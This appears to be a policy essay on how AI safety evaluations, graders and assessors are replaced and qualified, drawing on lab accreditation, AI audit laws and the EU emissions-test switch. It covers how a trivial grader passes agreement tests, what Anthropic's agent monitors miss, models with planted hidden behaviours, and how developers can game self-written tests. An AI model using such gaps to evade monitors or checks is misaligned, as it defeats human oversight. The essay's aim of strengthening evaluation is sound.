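The case for expert judgement is that tests tend to use tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers, which AI models are especially good at. Mythos Preview beat the marks for top human performance on nearly every task, but staff still caught it making mistakes that a careful colleague would not make. Under a threshold based only on the tasks, the model would have counted as a replacement for people whose work it couldn't do. Experts can also notice a new problem before anyone has written a test for it.

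The case against relying on staff surveys is that nobody can repeat the measurement. Anthropic used to survey mainly heavy users of its models, but included a wider range of staff for Opus 4.6. It also followed up on respondents' answers for one model but not the next. Any of these differences could explain a change in the results. The respondents also work for a company that wants to release the model, and most of them can't observe its effect on the whole company.

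Expert judgement works better for explaining a test result or raising an alarm than as the main evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a few staff report that a model can do their job, the company has reason to investigate. Doubts from a few staff are weaker evidence that it can't, because they may not have found the right way to use the model.

A company can make later judgements easier to compare by surveying staff while its measured tasks still work. If staff say that a model is far from the threshold and the task results show the same, the company learns something about how reliable its staff's judgement is. It can also keep the same questions and some of the same respondents from one model to the next. It can save the instructions and files behind published failures and give them to every new model. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 failed a significant number of real research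 tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. A random sample of real research tasks, graded by people who don't know whether a model or a colleague did them, would combine much of the realism of judgement with a result that others can check.

### Testing a model grader against people

When a model is to replace human graders, people can still grade the same answers for comparison. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a formal procedure for this comparison. The procedure tests whether the model agrees with a group of people about as well as one of the group's own members does. It doesn't require perfect agreement, since people disagree with each other.

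1. At least three people and the model grade the same items independently.
2. The assessor sets one person aside. For each item, the assessor checks whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining people. The better one wins the item, and both win if they tie.
3. The assessor calculates the share of items that each of them won. The model succeeds against that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε.
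4. The assessor repeats the comparison with each of the other people set aside in turn.
5. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

The margin allows for a model being cheaper and faster than human graders. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1 when the graders are crowd workers and 0.2 when they are experts, because experts cost more. They also adjust the significance level for the number of comparisons.

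Suppose three reviewers and a model grade 100 chatbot replies as safe or harmful, and the assessor compares the model with one reviewer, Ana, by how well each agrees with the other two. The model agrees better on 6 replies, Ana agrees better on 10, and they tie on 84. Counting ties as wins for both, the model wins 90% and Ana 94%, a difference of 4 points with a standard error of about 4 points. If the model may trail by up to 20 points, the margin for replacing an expert, it is within the limit by 16 points, or four standard errors, and passes easily. With the 10-point margin for replacing a crowd worker, it is within the limit by only 6 points, or 1.5 standard errors, which is not significant. The same grades can therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker, which is a strange result for a safety test.

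The procedure usually needs only 50 to 100 items graded by three people. Calderon and colleagues tried it with six models on ten sets of human-graded language and image tasks. Models could sometimes replace the people, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones. Results also varied with the prompt. A pass therefore applies to one model with one set of instructions on one kind of task, and the assessor should repeat the test after changing any of them.

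### How a useless grader can pass

Average agreement is a poor measure of how a grader handles rare cases. Suppose one of the 100 replies contains dangerous medical advice, which all three reviewers notice. Each reviewer also wrongly marks three safe replies as harmful, a different three each time. A grader that marks every reply as safe will do better than each reviewer on three replies and worse on one. Since ties count as wins for both, the grader wins 99% of the items and the reviewer wins 97%. The grader therefore passes the alternative annotator test, even with the smaller margin, although it would never catch a dangerous reply.

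The test can also penalise the best reviewer. Suppose only one of the three reviewers is a pharmacist, who spots a harmful combination of medicines that the others miss. When the assessor sets the pharmacist aside, the other two agree that the reply is safe, so a model that makes the same mistake scores higher than the pharmacist on that item.

Assessors can deal with both problems by deliberately collecting serious cases and reporting the results on them separately. The grader that marks everything as safe would get all of these serious cases wrong. Where cases require special knowledge, specialists should first agree on the right answer, and the assessor should compare the model with that answer rather than with a majority vote. The alternative annotator test is still useful for ordinary cases, where the amount that people disagree with each other is a reasonable guide to how much disagreement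 to accept.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, published with the index, shows how rare the important cases can be. In August, an automated monitor checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A monitor that blocked nothing would have matched it on 99.998% of decisions. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people saw about 50. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, so it must leave roughly 50 to 100 million unflagged each week.

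The 50 flagged transcripts can help people judge false alarms, but they don't show what the system missed. Randomly checking unflagged transcripts wouldn't help much either. If one in a million contained a serious problem, there would be 50 to 100 such cases a week, but reading 1,000 transcripts would give only about a 0.1% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic would learn more by adding transcripts with known problems and checking whether the system flags them.

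## How do qualified assessors and independent review stay in place during the switch?

When a test changes, the people who wrote the new one may be the only people able to run it, because assessors skilled at the old test may lack skills the new one requires. At the hypothetical bank, staff who spent years reading conversations learned to spot a reply that sounds like a refusal but gives away half an account number. They may never have set up a test environment, which they would need to do if the next test has the chatbot operate the bank's software. They would also need to notice when a tool has failed or when a time limit has stopped the chatbot just before it would have leaked something.

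Such mistakes can matter a lot. For example, an assessor new to ARC-AGI-3 could easily have missed the two settings that nearly tripled OpenAI's score. An organisation that replaces a test therefore has to replace or retrain its assessors and find someone outside the project who understands the new test well enough to check it.

### What testing laboratories must prove

Laboratories that test drinking water or building materials have the same problem whenever their methods change. An accreditation body inspects each laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratory competence. It normally approves the laboratory for a stated range of tests, so approval to measure lead in water doesn't cover pesticides.

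Under the standard, verifying a method means that a laboratory shows it can carry out the method properly before using it, while validating a method means showing that the method itself is suitable for its purpose. When the issuing body revises a method, laboratories have to repeat the verification as far as necessary.

SWE-bench Pro shows why a new test needs both qualified assessors and independent review. CAIS verified that it could run the benchmark properly, but so many tasks were broken that even a competent assessor would have got misleading results.

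ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to validate the methods they develop and the standard methods they modify. This requirement would cover most AI evaluations today, because the field has few standard methods. A new harness or model judge would count as a modification, and the assessor would have to determine whether it affects the original validation.

Laboratories must also authorise staff for particular jobs and keep checking their competence. In an AI evaluation, one person might be approved to grade transcripts but not to set up the harness, and another might be approved to do both but not to sign the final report. When the test changes, the organisation can check its records to see which approvals still apply. The bank's transcript readers could probably keep their approval to grade conversations, but someone would have to earn a new approval to run the software.

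Proficiency testing compares laboratories with each other. An organiser sends the same sample to all of them without revealing the answer, and commonly gives each one a score:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and *σ* is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A laboratory that scores above 3 or below −3 has to find out what went wrong.

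Suppose several organisations test the same chatbot, which has an accepted failure rate of 12%, and the organiser sets *σ* at 2 percentage points. An organisation that reports 5% gets a score of (5 − 12) / 2 = −3.5. It may be grading too leniently, or its setup may be preventing the chatbot from failing. If no other organisation had tested the chatbot, nobody would have had a reason to question the 5%.

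When a test is new, the accepted value may have to come from the test's author, because nobody else has run it. Assessors who match that value have shown only that they can follow the author's procedure, including any mistakes in it. The organiser can reduce this problem by using a system with seeded faults, where the right answer doesn't depend on the author's opinion.

### Lessons from replacing animal tests

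Toxicologists have replaced whole tests before. In 2005 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published Guidance Document 34, which explains how to validate new and updated tests of chemical hazards. Many of the tests validated this way replace animal experiments.

The guidance calls for evidence that a test gives the same results when a laboratory repeats it and when different laboratories run it. Developers have to supply a detailed protocol, compare the new results with existing data and make the data available for expert review. Laboratories should preferably work with coded chemicals, so the staff don't know which ones are harmful.

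The most useful step for AI may be transferring a test to a laboratory that did not help develop it. If that laboratory follows the protocol and gets different results, the protocol probably leaves out something the developers know.

All laboratories that later adopt the test also have to show that they can perform it. For example, toxicologists can now test chemicals for skin irritation on reconstructed human skin instead of rabbits. The OECD's guideline for this method lists ten substances with known effects that a laboratory should use to demonstrate its proficiency before using the method routinely.

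AI assessors could have a similar reference set of models whose behaviour is already known. The 56 models with planted behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues trained for AuditBench would be a reasonable start, since they are versions of an open model and anyone can keep copies. The organiser would have to hide which model has which behaviour, and train new models once assessors had learned the answers.

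Other parts of the OECD's approach are harder to copy. Chemical laboratories must carry out each procedure by hand or on their own equipment, so their agreement is real evidence. Two AI assessors who download the same harness can agree almost perfectly because they ran the same code with the same bugs. The check is better if the receiving team builds its own setup from the written instructions, or at least inspects the code before running it.

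Publishing the full protocol also risks contamination if it includes the tasks. Its authors can publish the instructions and a practice set, and give assessors the live tasks under confidentiality terms. A laboratory can store a chemical for years, but a provider may update or withdraw an AI model before a second assessor has tested it.

Time is the other difficulty. Validating an alternative to an animal test often takes years, whereas Artificial Analysis used four different tests in one slot of its coding index in about six months. Nobody could run a large study for every such change. One outside team could repeat the affected tasks after a minor correction, and the organisation could reserve studies by several teams for new tests that will decide whether a potentially dangerous model is safe to release.

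### Training and approving new assessors

The handover should begin while the old test is still in use. The new test's authors and the old test's assessors can grade the same cases separately and then discuss their disagreements. The cases should include failures that the old test caught, because the new test's authors may never have seen them. Both groups learn from this, and the organisation keeps knowledge that the old assessors never wrote down.

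Suppose an author and an assessor from the old test each grade 100 transcripts.

| | Assessor says harmful | Assessor says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author says harmful | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Author says safe | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

They agree on 88 transcripts, which sounds good. But most of the transcripts are safe, so two people who handed out these numbers of grades at random would agree 70.4% of the time:

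(0.20 × 0.16) + (0.80 × 0.84) = 0.704

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59. Of the 20 transcripts that the author considered harmful, the assessor marked 8 as safe, a miss rate of 40% if the author is right.

The author may be wrong, so a third person should judge the 12 disputed transcripts without knowing who gave which grade. If that person sides with the assessor on several of them, the grading instructions need correcting, and the author needs to regrade any earlier results that relied on those instructions.

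After training, the two grade 100 new transcripts. This time they agree on 95, kappa is 0.85, and the assessor misses only 2 of the 20 that the author calls harmful. These results are much better, but with only 20 harmful cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 1% to 32%. The organisation should add more harmful cases before letting the assessor work alone on a safety test. With 29 cases and no misses, the upper limit would fall to about 10%.

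Meanwhile, existing approvals should remain valid for the old test so that evaluations can continue. Converting them into approvals for the new test without evidence would defeat the purpose of having approvals, although refusing to convert them automatically may offend experienced people and cause delays. Experienced assessors can skip the parts of the training they already know, provided they pass the same final check as everyone else.

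The old approvals should end once enough assessors have qualified on the new test. The number needed depends partly on the workload. If each evaluation takes a team two weeks, a team that works 46 weeks a year can do 23, so a regulator that expects 60 evaluations a year would need three teams. The assessors should also come from at least two organisations besides the test's author, so that these organisations can check each other's work.

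Sometimes the old test is too faulty to keep using even for a few months. The new test's author may then have to carry out the first official evaluations, with a second party repeating part of the work. If the author grades 5% of transcripts wrongly, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But regrading saved transcripts won't reveal a fault in the harness, so the second party should also run some of the tasks itself.

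### What makes a review independent?

A reviewer with no financial ties to a developer can still have little independence. Independence also depends on who chose the test, who controls access to the model and the results, and who decides what the public can read.

Changing tests creates conflicts of interest. Assessors who have built a business around the old test have a reason to defend it, and the new test's author may earn money from licences, training or publicity if it succeeds. Datacurve, for example, had its own benchmark to promote when it criticised SWE-bench Pro. Someone with no stake in either test should therefore decide whether the new one is good enough. The developer whose models will take the test should not decide alone.

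Developers usually pay for outside assessments, since few others have the money or the motive. A fixed fee removes the most obvious incentive to give a pass, but an assessor may still hope that the developer will hire it again. A regulator can make rehiring less of an incentive by assigning assessors and having developers pay into a common fund. A multi-year contract that the developer can't cancel because of a bad result would also help.

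A reviewer who receives only a summary can check whether the conclusion follows from it, but can't discover that a grader misread the transcripts or that the developer left out failed runs. During a switch, the reviewer needs the raw results from both tests, the exact model versions and settings, and a list of the runs the developer excluded, with reasons. For a safety test, the reviewer may also need access to the model without its usual safeguards.

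An assessor who can't publish unfavorable findings is of little use to outsiders. Anthropic, for example, had the right to veto METR's review of its February report. The parties can avoid most disputes by agreeing before the assessment on what the developer may redact and when the report will appear. The report should also mark each redaction and explain why the developer made it.

### When a developer writes the test its own model must pass

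Developers often know best how their models fail, so stopping them from writing tests would waste that knowledge. OpenAI, for example, built its Production Benchmarks from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and no outsider had access to the same material.

But a developer that writes its own test can make its model pass without obviously cheating. Suppose a draft test has ten kinds of request with equal numbers of tasks. A model fails on 1% of the tasks in eight of them and on 11% in the other two. Its average failure rate is 3%, which is above the 2% limit for passing. If the developer then decides that the two difficult kinds are unrealistic and removes them, the failure rate drops to 1% and the model passes.

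The developer may sincerely believe that the two tasks it removed are unrealistic. An outside assessor who reran the final test would get the same 1% and find nothing wrong. To notice the problem, the assessor would have to see the draft test and know that the developer removed the tasks after seeing the results.

The organisation responsible for the decision can let the developer propose tasks while outsiders control the final selection. An outsider can draw the tasks at random from a large pool, add some that the developer hasn't seen, and set the pass mark before the model takes the test. The outsider can also run the test on other companies' models and on a model with deliberately added faults. If the developer's model does far better than its rivals on the developer's tasks but not on the outsider's, the developer's tasks probably favour it.

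Developers can influence the harness as well, so an outsider should also run the test in a standard harness and publish both results, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra.

### The rules so far

Legislators have started to define who may assess AI systems, though most of the requirements apply only from 2028 or later. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for independent external evaluators. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), no other state had required one.

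California's governor signed two more laws in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 lets the state designate expert assessors called independent verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

| Text | Force | What makes an assessor qualified | What happens when a test changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Voluntary | Expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models, and adequate security | No procedure for requalifying assessors |
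| Illinois SB 315 | Audits required from 2028 | Demonstrated competence, including experience of engaging experts in frontier-model safety | Developer must justify material changes to its safety framework |
| California AB 1405 | Registration required from 2029 | A team with the knowledge, skills and abilities the audit needs | Auditor must update out-of-date registered information within 90 days |
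| California SB 813 | Voluntary, with criteria due by 2028 | Technical expertise and independence, under criteria still to come | Designated organisation reports changes once a year |

None of the four requires assessors to prove their competence again when they switch to a new test.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission. This is especially valuable for a new test, because a developer that kept the questions could train on them.

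Developers don't always need an outside evaluator. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they are exempt if they can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator or if their model is "similarly safe" to a model that has already complied with the code. Whether a model is similarly safe depends partly on whether its benchmark scores are comparable.

A change of benchmark could therefore determine whether anyone outside the company examines a model. Suppose a new model and an older, approved one both score 90% on a nearly saturated test of a dangerous skill. On a harder test, the older model scores 30% and the new one 55%. The old test would support exempting the new model from outside review and the harder one would count against it, so the choice of test shouldn't be left to the developer.

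The Illinois law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It forbids both financial interests between auditor and developer and payment that depends on the audit's results. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions where necessary.

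The audit examines whether the developer complies with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised and never judge whether those tests were any good. A company that replaced a test named in its framework might have to publish a justification within 30 days, but only if the modification was "material". If the framework promised "suitable evaluations" but didn't name them, the company could switch tests without changing the framework.

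California's AB 1405 has stricter rules on independence. Auditors can't evaluate their own work, including an assessment they designed for the client. Someone who leaves a job at a company can't audit it for the next 12 months if the job involved the subject of the audit. Auditors also can't look for a job at the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped them from working for a client in the 12 months after an audit, but the legislature dropped that rule.

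The ban on auditing one's own work could leave a new test without a qualified outside auditor during a switch. A firm that designs a new test for a developer may at first be the only outsider that can run it, yet the law would bar the firm from auditing that test for the developer. This is a good reason to train a second organisation before the new test comes into use.

Under AB 1405, auditors must also register a description of their procedures and explain the basis for any claims about accuracy or validity. Their reports must state what they did not assess and any important gaps in their access. Those requirements would help a reader judge a new test. The law is easier for licensed accountants to satisfy, because they meet many of its requirements by following their profession's own standards. Those standards include a general duty of competence, which is weaker evidence of skill than having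 run the test correctly on known cases.

SB 813 comes closest to dealing with a change of test. An organisation applying for designation must name the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and later report any changes to these. But the first report comes no sooner than 12 months after designation, so an organisation could use a new benchmark for a year before telling the state. The agency in charge can suspend or remove organisations that fail to meet appropriate standards, and it has until 2028 to write the procedures for this. Those procedures could require evidence of competence on each new test.

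Companies have also made voluntary commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, six companies signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is not legally enforceable, so in practice the companies can decide for themselves who is qualified and how to handle a change of test.

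### Are there enough qualified assessors?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, which summarises public hearings, the Chamber argued that the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them would encourage "inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, also opposed the bill in *Assembly Bill 1405* (2025).

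The chamber is right that registration is weak evidence of an auditor's skill. AB 1405 states that registration is not an endorsement, and it requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones exist.

The head of the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, who supports the bill, replied that businesses couldn't function without audited financial statements. The comparison supports having auditors, but financial auditors can rely on detailed accounting standards and a long professional history. AI assessors have much less to rely on, and every change of test makes some of what they have learned obsolete.

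People develop standards by doing assessments and comparing results, so making assessors wait for standards before they can work would probably not help. The legislature moved the start of registration from 2027 to 2029, and regulators and companies could use the extra time to build shared reference cases and run proficiency tests.

Demand for qualified assessors may grow faster than supply. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, predicting that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit", with more rules to come from other states and possibly the federal government. If each developer also keeps changing its tests, the few qualified teams could spend much of their time learning new ones. A common set of tasks and harness would reduce that burden, but would also make every assessor vulnerable to the same errors.

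A developer that designs a complicated test may truthfully claim that no outsider can run it, and might use that scarcity as an excuse to seek the EU code's exemption. The argument fails if an outsider can examine the same risk with a different test. The code bases qualification on expertise in the risk and experience evaluating models, so an evaluator doesn't have to master the developer's own method.

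### Can assessors be independent if developers control access?

Outside assessors need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, and an assessor that criticises a developer may find it harder to get access next time. In the worst case, developers would favour the assessors least likely to find problems.

A legal right of access would make assessors less dependent on goodwill, but the Illinois law gives auditors access to "materials" and doesn't expressly mention running new tests on the model. Developers may also require auditors to review documents on site and may restrict note-taking. These precautions can be justified, since a leak of an unreleased model or its security details could do serious harm, but they make it difficult for a second assessor to repeat the work. One solution is for the developer to keep a sealed copy of the full records on site for a later reviewer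 to examine.

Embedded evaluators should have better access, because they can watch a new test being built, see the tasks that developers discard and hear staff's doubts. But working alongside a team every day may lead them to share its assumptions or make them reluctant to embarrass it. Financial auditors have the same problem, and US law requires the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to step down after five years. AI companies could rotate embedded evaluators in a similar way, with overlapping terms so that someone independent still remembers what the old test caught when the new one replaces it.

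## When should a regime retire a test, and by what rules should it switch?

Even when qualified people can run a new test, someone has to decide when to stop relying on the old one. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) proposes a procedure for that decision, but it covers withdrawing a test more thoroughly than adopting its successor. A change in the EU's car-emissions test shows what can go wrong during the switch.

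### Seven reasons to withdraw a benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues use "deprecation" to mean telling people not to evaluate current or future models with a benchmark. They list seven possible reasons for deprecating a benchmark and illustrate most of them with real tests.

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Leading models score near the maximum on MMLU |
| Contamination | Models have memorised questions that leaked into their training data |
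| Statistical bias | A test of spotting rare anomalies contains mostly normal cases, so a model that always answers "normal" scores well |
| Wrong answer keys | Reviewers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked in MMLU, and in 6.49% of its questions overall |
| Obsolete task | A test gives unscrambling letters the same weight as causal reasoning |
| Outdated assumptions | A test hides one fact in a long text, but users now need models to find and combine several |
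| Changed meanings | A word that was harmless when people labelled the data may since have become an insult |

Maintainers can often deal with bias, leaks or a few wrong answers by withdrawing or correcting the faulty tasks and publishing a new version, which is called partial deprecation. They usually need to retire the whole test, or fully deprecate it, when its task is obsolete or it relies on an outdated assumption, because correcting the answers would not make the test relevant again.

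The procedure has three phases, including an assessment phase in which the maintainers regularly check scores, published criticism and users' complaints. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal to a named contact and may propose partial deprecation instead. Each appeal must be answered by a deadline. San Joaquin and colleagues also want a board of independent experts to review decisions.

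The maintainers then write a report that gives the reasons, the timetable, any alternative tests, and instructions for reading past results. In the notification phase, they announce the decision wherever they published the benchmark and clearly mark the benchmark as retired, much as journals mark retracted articles. They also contact users whose evaluations may no longer be valid.

A government agency can follow the same procedure if the benchmark's creators can't or won't. San Joaquin and colleagues imagine a university group that runs out of money to maintain a test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals. A safety institute asks the group to withdraw the test, waits a set time for a reply and then withdraws the test without the group. In an urgent case, the institute acts first and hears the appeal afterwards.

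They also wrote two fictional deprecation reports based on real faults in SWE-bench. The report on the original benchmark gives users six months to move to SWE-bench Verified and says the old results are no longer valid for comparison. The report on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, tells users to remove the faulty tasks and recalculate old scores. Recalculating preserves more evidence, and anyone who has kept the results for each task can do it.

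The hypothetical deadline for moving to Verified was November 2025, and OpenAI stopped recommending Verified three months later. Under the procedure, a report should name an alternative if one exists, but nobody has to show that the alternative works or covers what the old test covered.

### Should the criteria include numbers?

San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds. They want the criteria to work like case law, with past decisions guiding later ones. This approach allows for differences between tests and for faults that nobody has seen yet, but it also gives anyone who benefits from the old test room to delay. They point out that AI companies have little reason to retire a benchmark on which their own models do well.

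A fixed threshold would leave less room for discretion, but the choice of threshold can be arbitrary. When Akhtar and colleagues based their saturation index on the top three models instead of the top five, only 48.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band. A regime that retired every test with "very high" saturation would retire different tests depending on how many models the index used, so it would have to fix the index's settings as well as the threshold in advance.

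El Filali and Bedar offer a simpler rule of thumb for new benchmarks. They consider a benchmark dead if the best model already scores 80% at launch, and recommend a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. This is sensible for a test that will rank leading models, but a regulator shouldn't adopt it as a general standard. Impossible tasks also lower the starting score, so the rule would favour a badly built benchmark over a sound one. And on a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, a high score at launch may mean that the models are safe in that respect.

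Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on the decision the test informs. If all of MMLU's errors caused correct answers to count as wrong, a perfect model would score about 93.5% and fail a pass mark of 95%. A pass mark of 60% would still be usable, though some models near it would fail unfairly. A better trigger than a universal error rate is whether correcting the known errors would reverse any past decision. A regime can apply that trigger to every test without requiring the same precision from each.

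Numbers are therefore most useful for starting a review. A person should still decide whether to retire the test, because a saturated safety test may be worth keeping to detect when models lose skills.

### How current practice handles retirement

MLCommons, a non-profit AI association, limits the use of withdrawn versions of its safety benchmark AILuminate, which grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent on how they respond to requests in 12 hazard categories. According to *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), anyone who publishes a result must give the version number and state that scores from withdrawn versions are out of date and unsuitable for judging safety or making decisions. Companies may still use a withdrawn version in their own development, and researchers may report new scores from it in papers that also include the newest version. If a company breaks these rules, MLCommons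 can publicly correct it, restrict its use of the AILuminate trademarks or permanently ban its system from the benchmark.

The rule stops companies from advertising an easy grade from an old version of the test, but it also discards old failures. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice under one version of the test doesn't become safe when MLCommons publishes the next. A pass should lapse after a reasonable time for retesting, but a confirmed failure should stand until someone shows that the developer has fixed it.

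The exception for internal development is valuable because it lets companies keep an old version of a test to check for regressions. San Joaquin and colleagues are stricter and want regulators to discourage the use of deprecated benchmarks. They also suggest that blocking access to models tested on those benchmarks would speed up retirement. Applied literally, that could punish a company for running the old test alongside the new one.

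Other efforts to improve benchmarks have paid less attention to retirement. Stanford HAI scored 24 benchmarks using 46 criteria, of which three concern maintenance and none concerns retirement. The reviewers said they couldn't evaluate the retirement of benchmarks still in use. But they could have checked whether each benchmark had a retirement plan, which San Joaquin and colleagues recommend writing when the benchmark is created.

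The reporting format *Evaluation Cards* has a field that shows whether a benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded. When the format's creators applied it to 635 benchmarks, the field was empty for all of them. The field is voluntary and their software doesn't fill it in automatically, so some of the benchmarks may still have retirement plans. But a buyer could not have learned from these cards that a benchmark's creators had withdrawn it. A longer checklist published with the format also has items for a retirement plan, a version history and a list of events that should trigger a new evaluation.

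### Who can change the tests under EU law?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators assess with tools including benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Article 51* lets the European Commission amend that threshold and supplement the benchmarks by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

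The power to retire a benchmark is less clear. Article 51 mentions supplementing benchmarks, while the explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 173* describes a broader power to amend them.

The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act, and Parliament or the Council can revoke its power to adopt such acts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, acts already in force would remain valid after a revocation, so a benchmark written into one could outlast the Commission's power to update it. Under *Article 97*, the power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

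Saturation could also change which models the extra duties apply to. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models. On a saturated benchmark, a much weaker model can match the leaders' scores. A harder benchmark might show that it is far behind, even though the model has not changed. Neither Article 51 nor Article 97 has a rule for classifications that relied on an earlier benchmark.

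These powers concern which models are subject to the extra duties. Developers have more influence over which tests they then run. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary EU code, companies recognise that they will often have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company may therefore have to change tests as methods improve, without waiting for an official list, but it may keep an old test that can conclusively rule out the risk.

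San Joaquin and colleagues propose that the EU's AI Office publish lists of deprecated benchmarks for dangerous abilities, with reasons, a timetable and an appeals process. Developers would then have to update their published safety reports by a set date. Unlike the code's general standard, such lists would give companies a common signal to stop using a faulty test.

### How the EU replaced its car-emissions test

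For years, the EU measured new cars' emissions in the laboratory with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which gave much lower figures than real driving. The EU replaced it with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which usually gives higher figures for the same car. A lot of money depended on the change, because each manufacturer had to keep the average carbon dioxide emissions of its new cars below a target or pay a penalty.

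The EU switched from NEDC to WLTP in steps. New types of car needed WLTP approval from September 2017, and almost all new cars needed it from September 2018. Manufacturers still had to meet their targets in NEDC values until the end of 2020, and WLTP targets applied from 2021.

To avoid testing every car twice, the Commission provided a program that used data from a car's WLTP test to simulate its NEDC result. Approval authorities or their technical services ran the program, and manufacturers could also do physical NEDC tests. Random checks were meant to catch manufacturers that declared NEDC values that were too low, and the Commission could raise their averages to correct for it.

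The targets also had to be converted. Oeko-Institut's *Changeover NEDC to WLTP*, by a German environmental research institute, explains that the law called for "comparable stringency" under both tests. The NEDC target for the whole EU fleet was 95 grams per kilometre from 2020. Each manufacturer's target for 2021 depended on its own results from 2020:

WLTP target = NEDC target × (average WLTP value / average NEDC value)

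Suppose a manufacturer's NEDC target is 95 grams, and its cars average 95 grams on the NEDC and 114 on the WLTP. Its new target is 114 grams. If it declares WLTP values that are 4.5% too high, its average and its new target both rise to about 119 grams. The inflated values don't affect its compliance with the 2020 target, which uses NEDC values, and they give it 5 extra grams from 2021.

The advantage could also carry over into later years. Oeko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* warned that basing the proposed 2025 and 2030 targets on the 2021 level gave manufacturers a huge, unintended incentive to raise that level. If the 2025 target required a 15% cut, the manufacturer in the example would have to reach only 101 grams instead of 97.

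### Were manufacturers inflating their results?

In July 2018, the European Commission said that manufacturers might be inflating their declared WLTP values. Its Joint Research Centre found in 114 sets of data that these values were on average 4.5% higher than measured ones, according to *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, by the BVRLA, a British vehicle-leasing association. Under the NEDC, declared values were typically about 4% lower than measured ones. Together, these differences would make the ratio of WLTP to NEDC values about 9% higher (1.045 / 0.96) when calculated from declared values than from measured ones.

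The researchers also found some evidence that manufacturers set up test cars to emit more in the WLTP and less in the NEDC. In *Documents reveal*, the campaign group Transport & Environment calculated that if the setup added 5% and the declaration another 4.5%, a car that should measure 100 grams would end up at about 110.

*EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (Müller, 2018) reported that manufacturers denied any trickery. Some of the 4.5% could have an innocent explanation, since a company unfamiliar with a new test may declare a cautious figure. But caution would not explain setting up cars differently for the two tests.

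Transport & Environment's *Ending the CO2 cheating* (2018) went further and argued that the companies had almost certainly colluded, because higher emissions mean higher taxes on a car and put its maker at a disadvantage. That inference is weaker, because all the manufacturers faced the same incentive and could have behaved the same way without an agreement.

The Commission proposed calculating the starting point for later targets from measured rather than declared WLTP values, according to Autovista24's *EU Commission wary of inflated CO2 levels in WLTP testing*. The EU adopted this approach, and the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Guidelines to Manufacturers* (2022) explain that the 2020 monitoring included measured WLTP values for this purpose. The Commission also revised the conversion procedure in December 2018.

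Measured values don't solve the problem of specially prepared test cars, and outsiders had difficulty checking the values. *On the way to "real-world" CO2 values*, from the transport research organisation ICCT, pointed out that public databases did not distinguish measured values from declared ones. Another option was to correct the targets later for the gap between measured and declared values. Oeko-Institut considered this second best, because targets would keep changing and each correction would arrive a year late.

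### Gaming a conversion between AI tests

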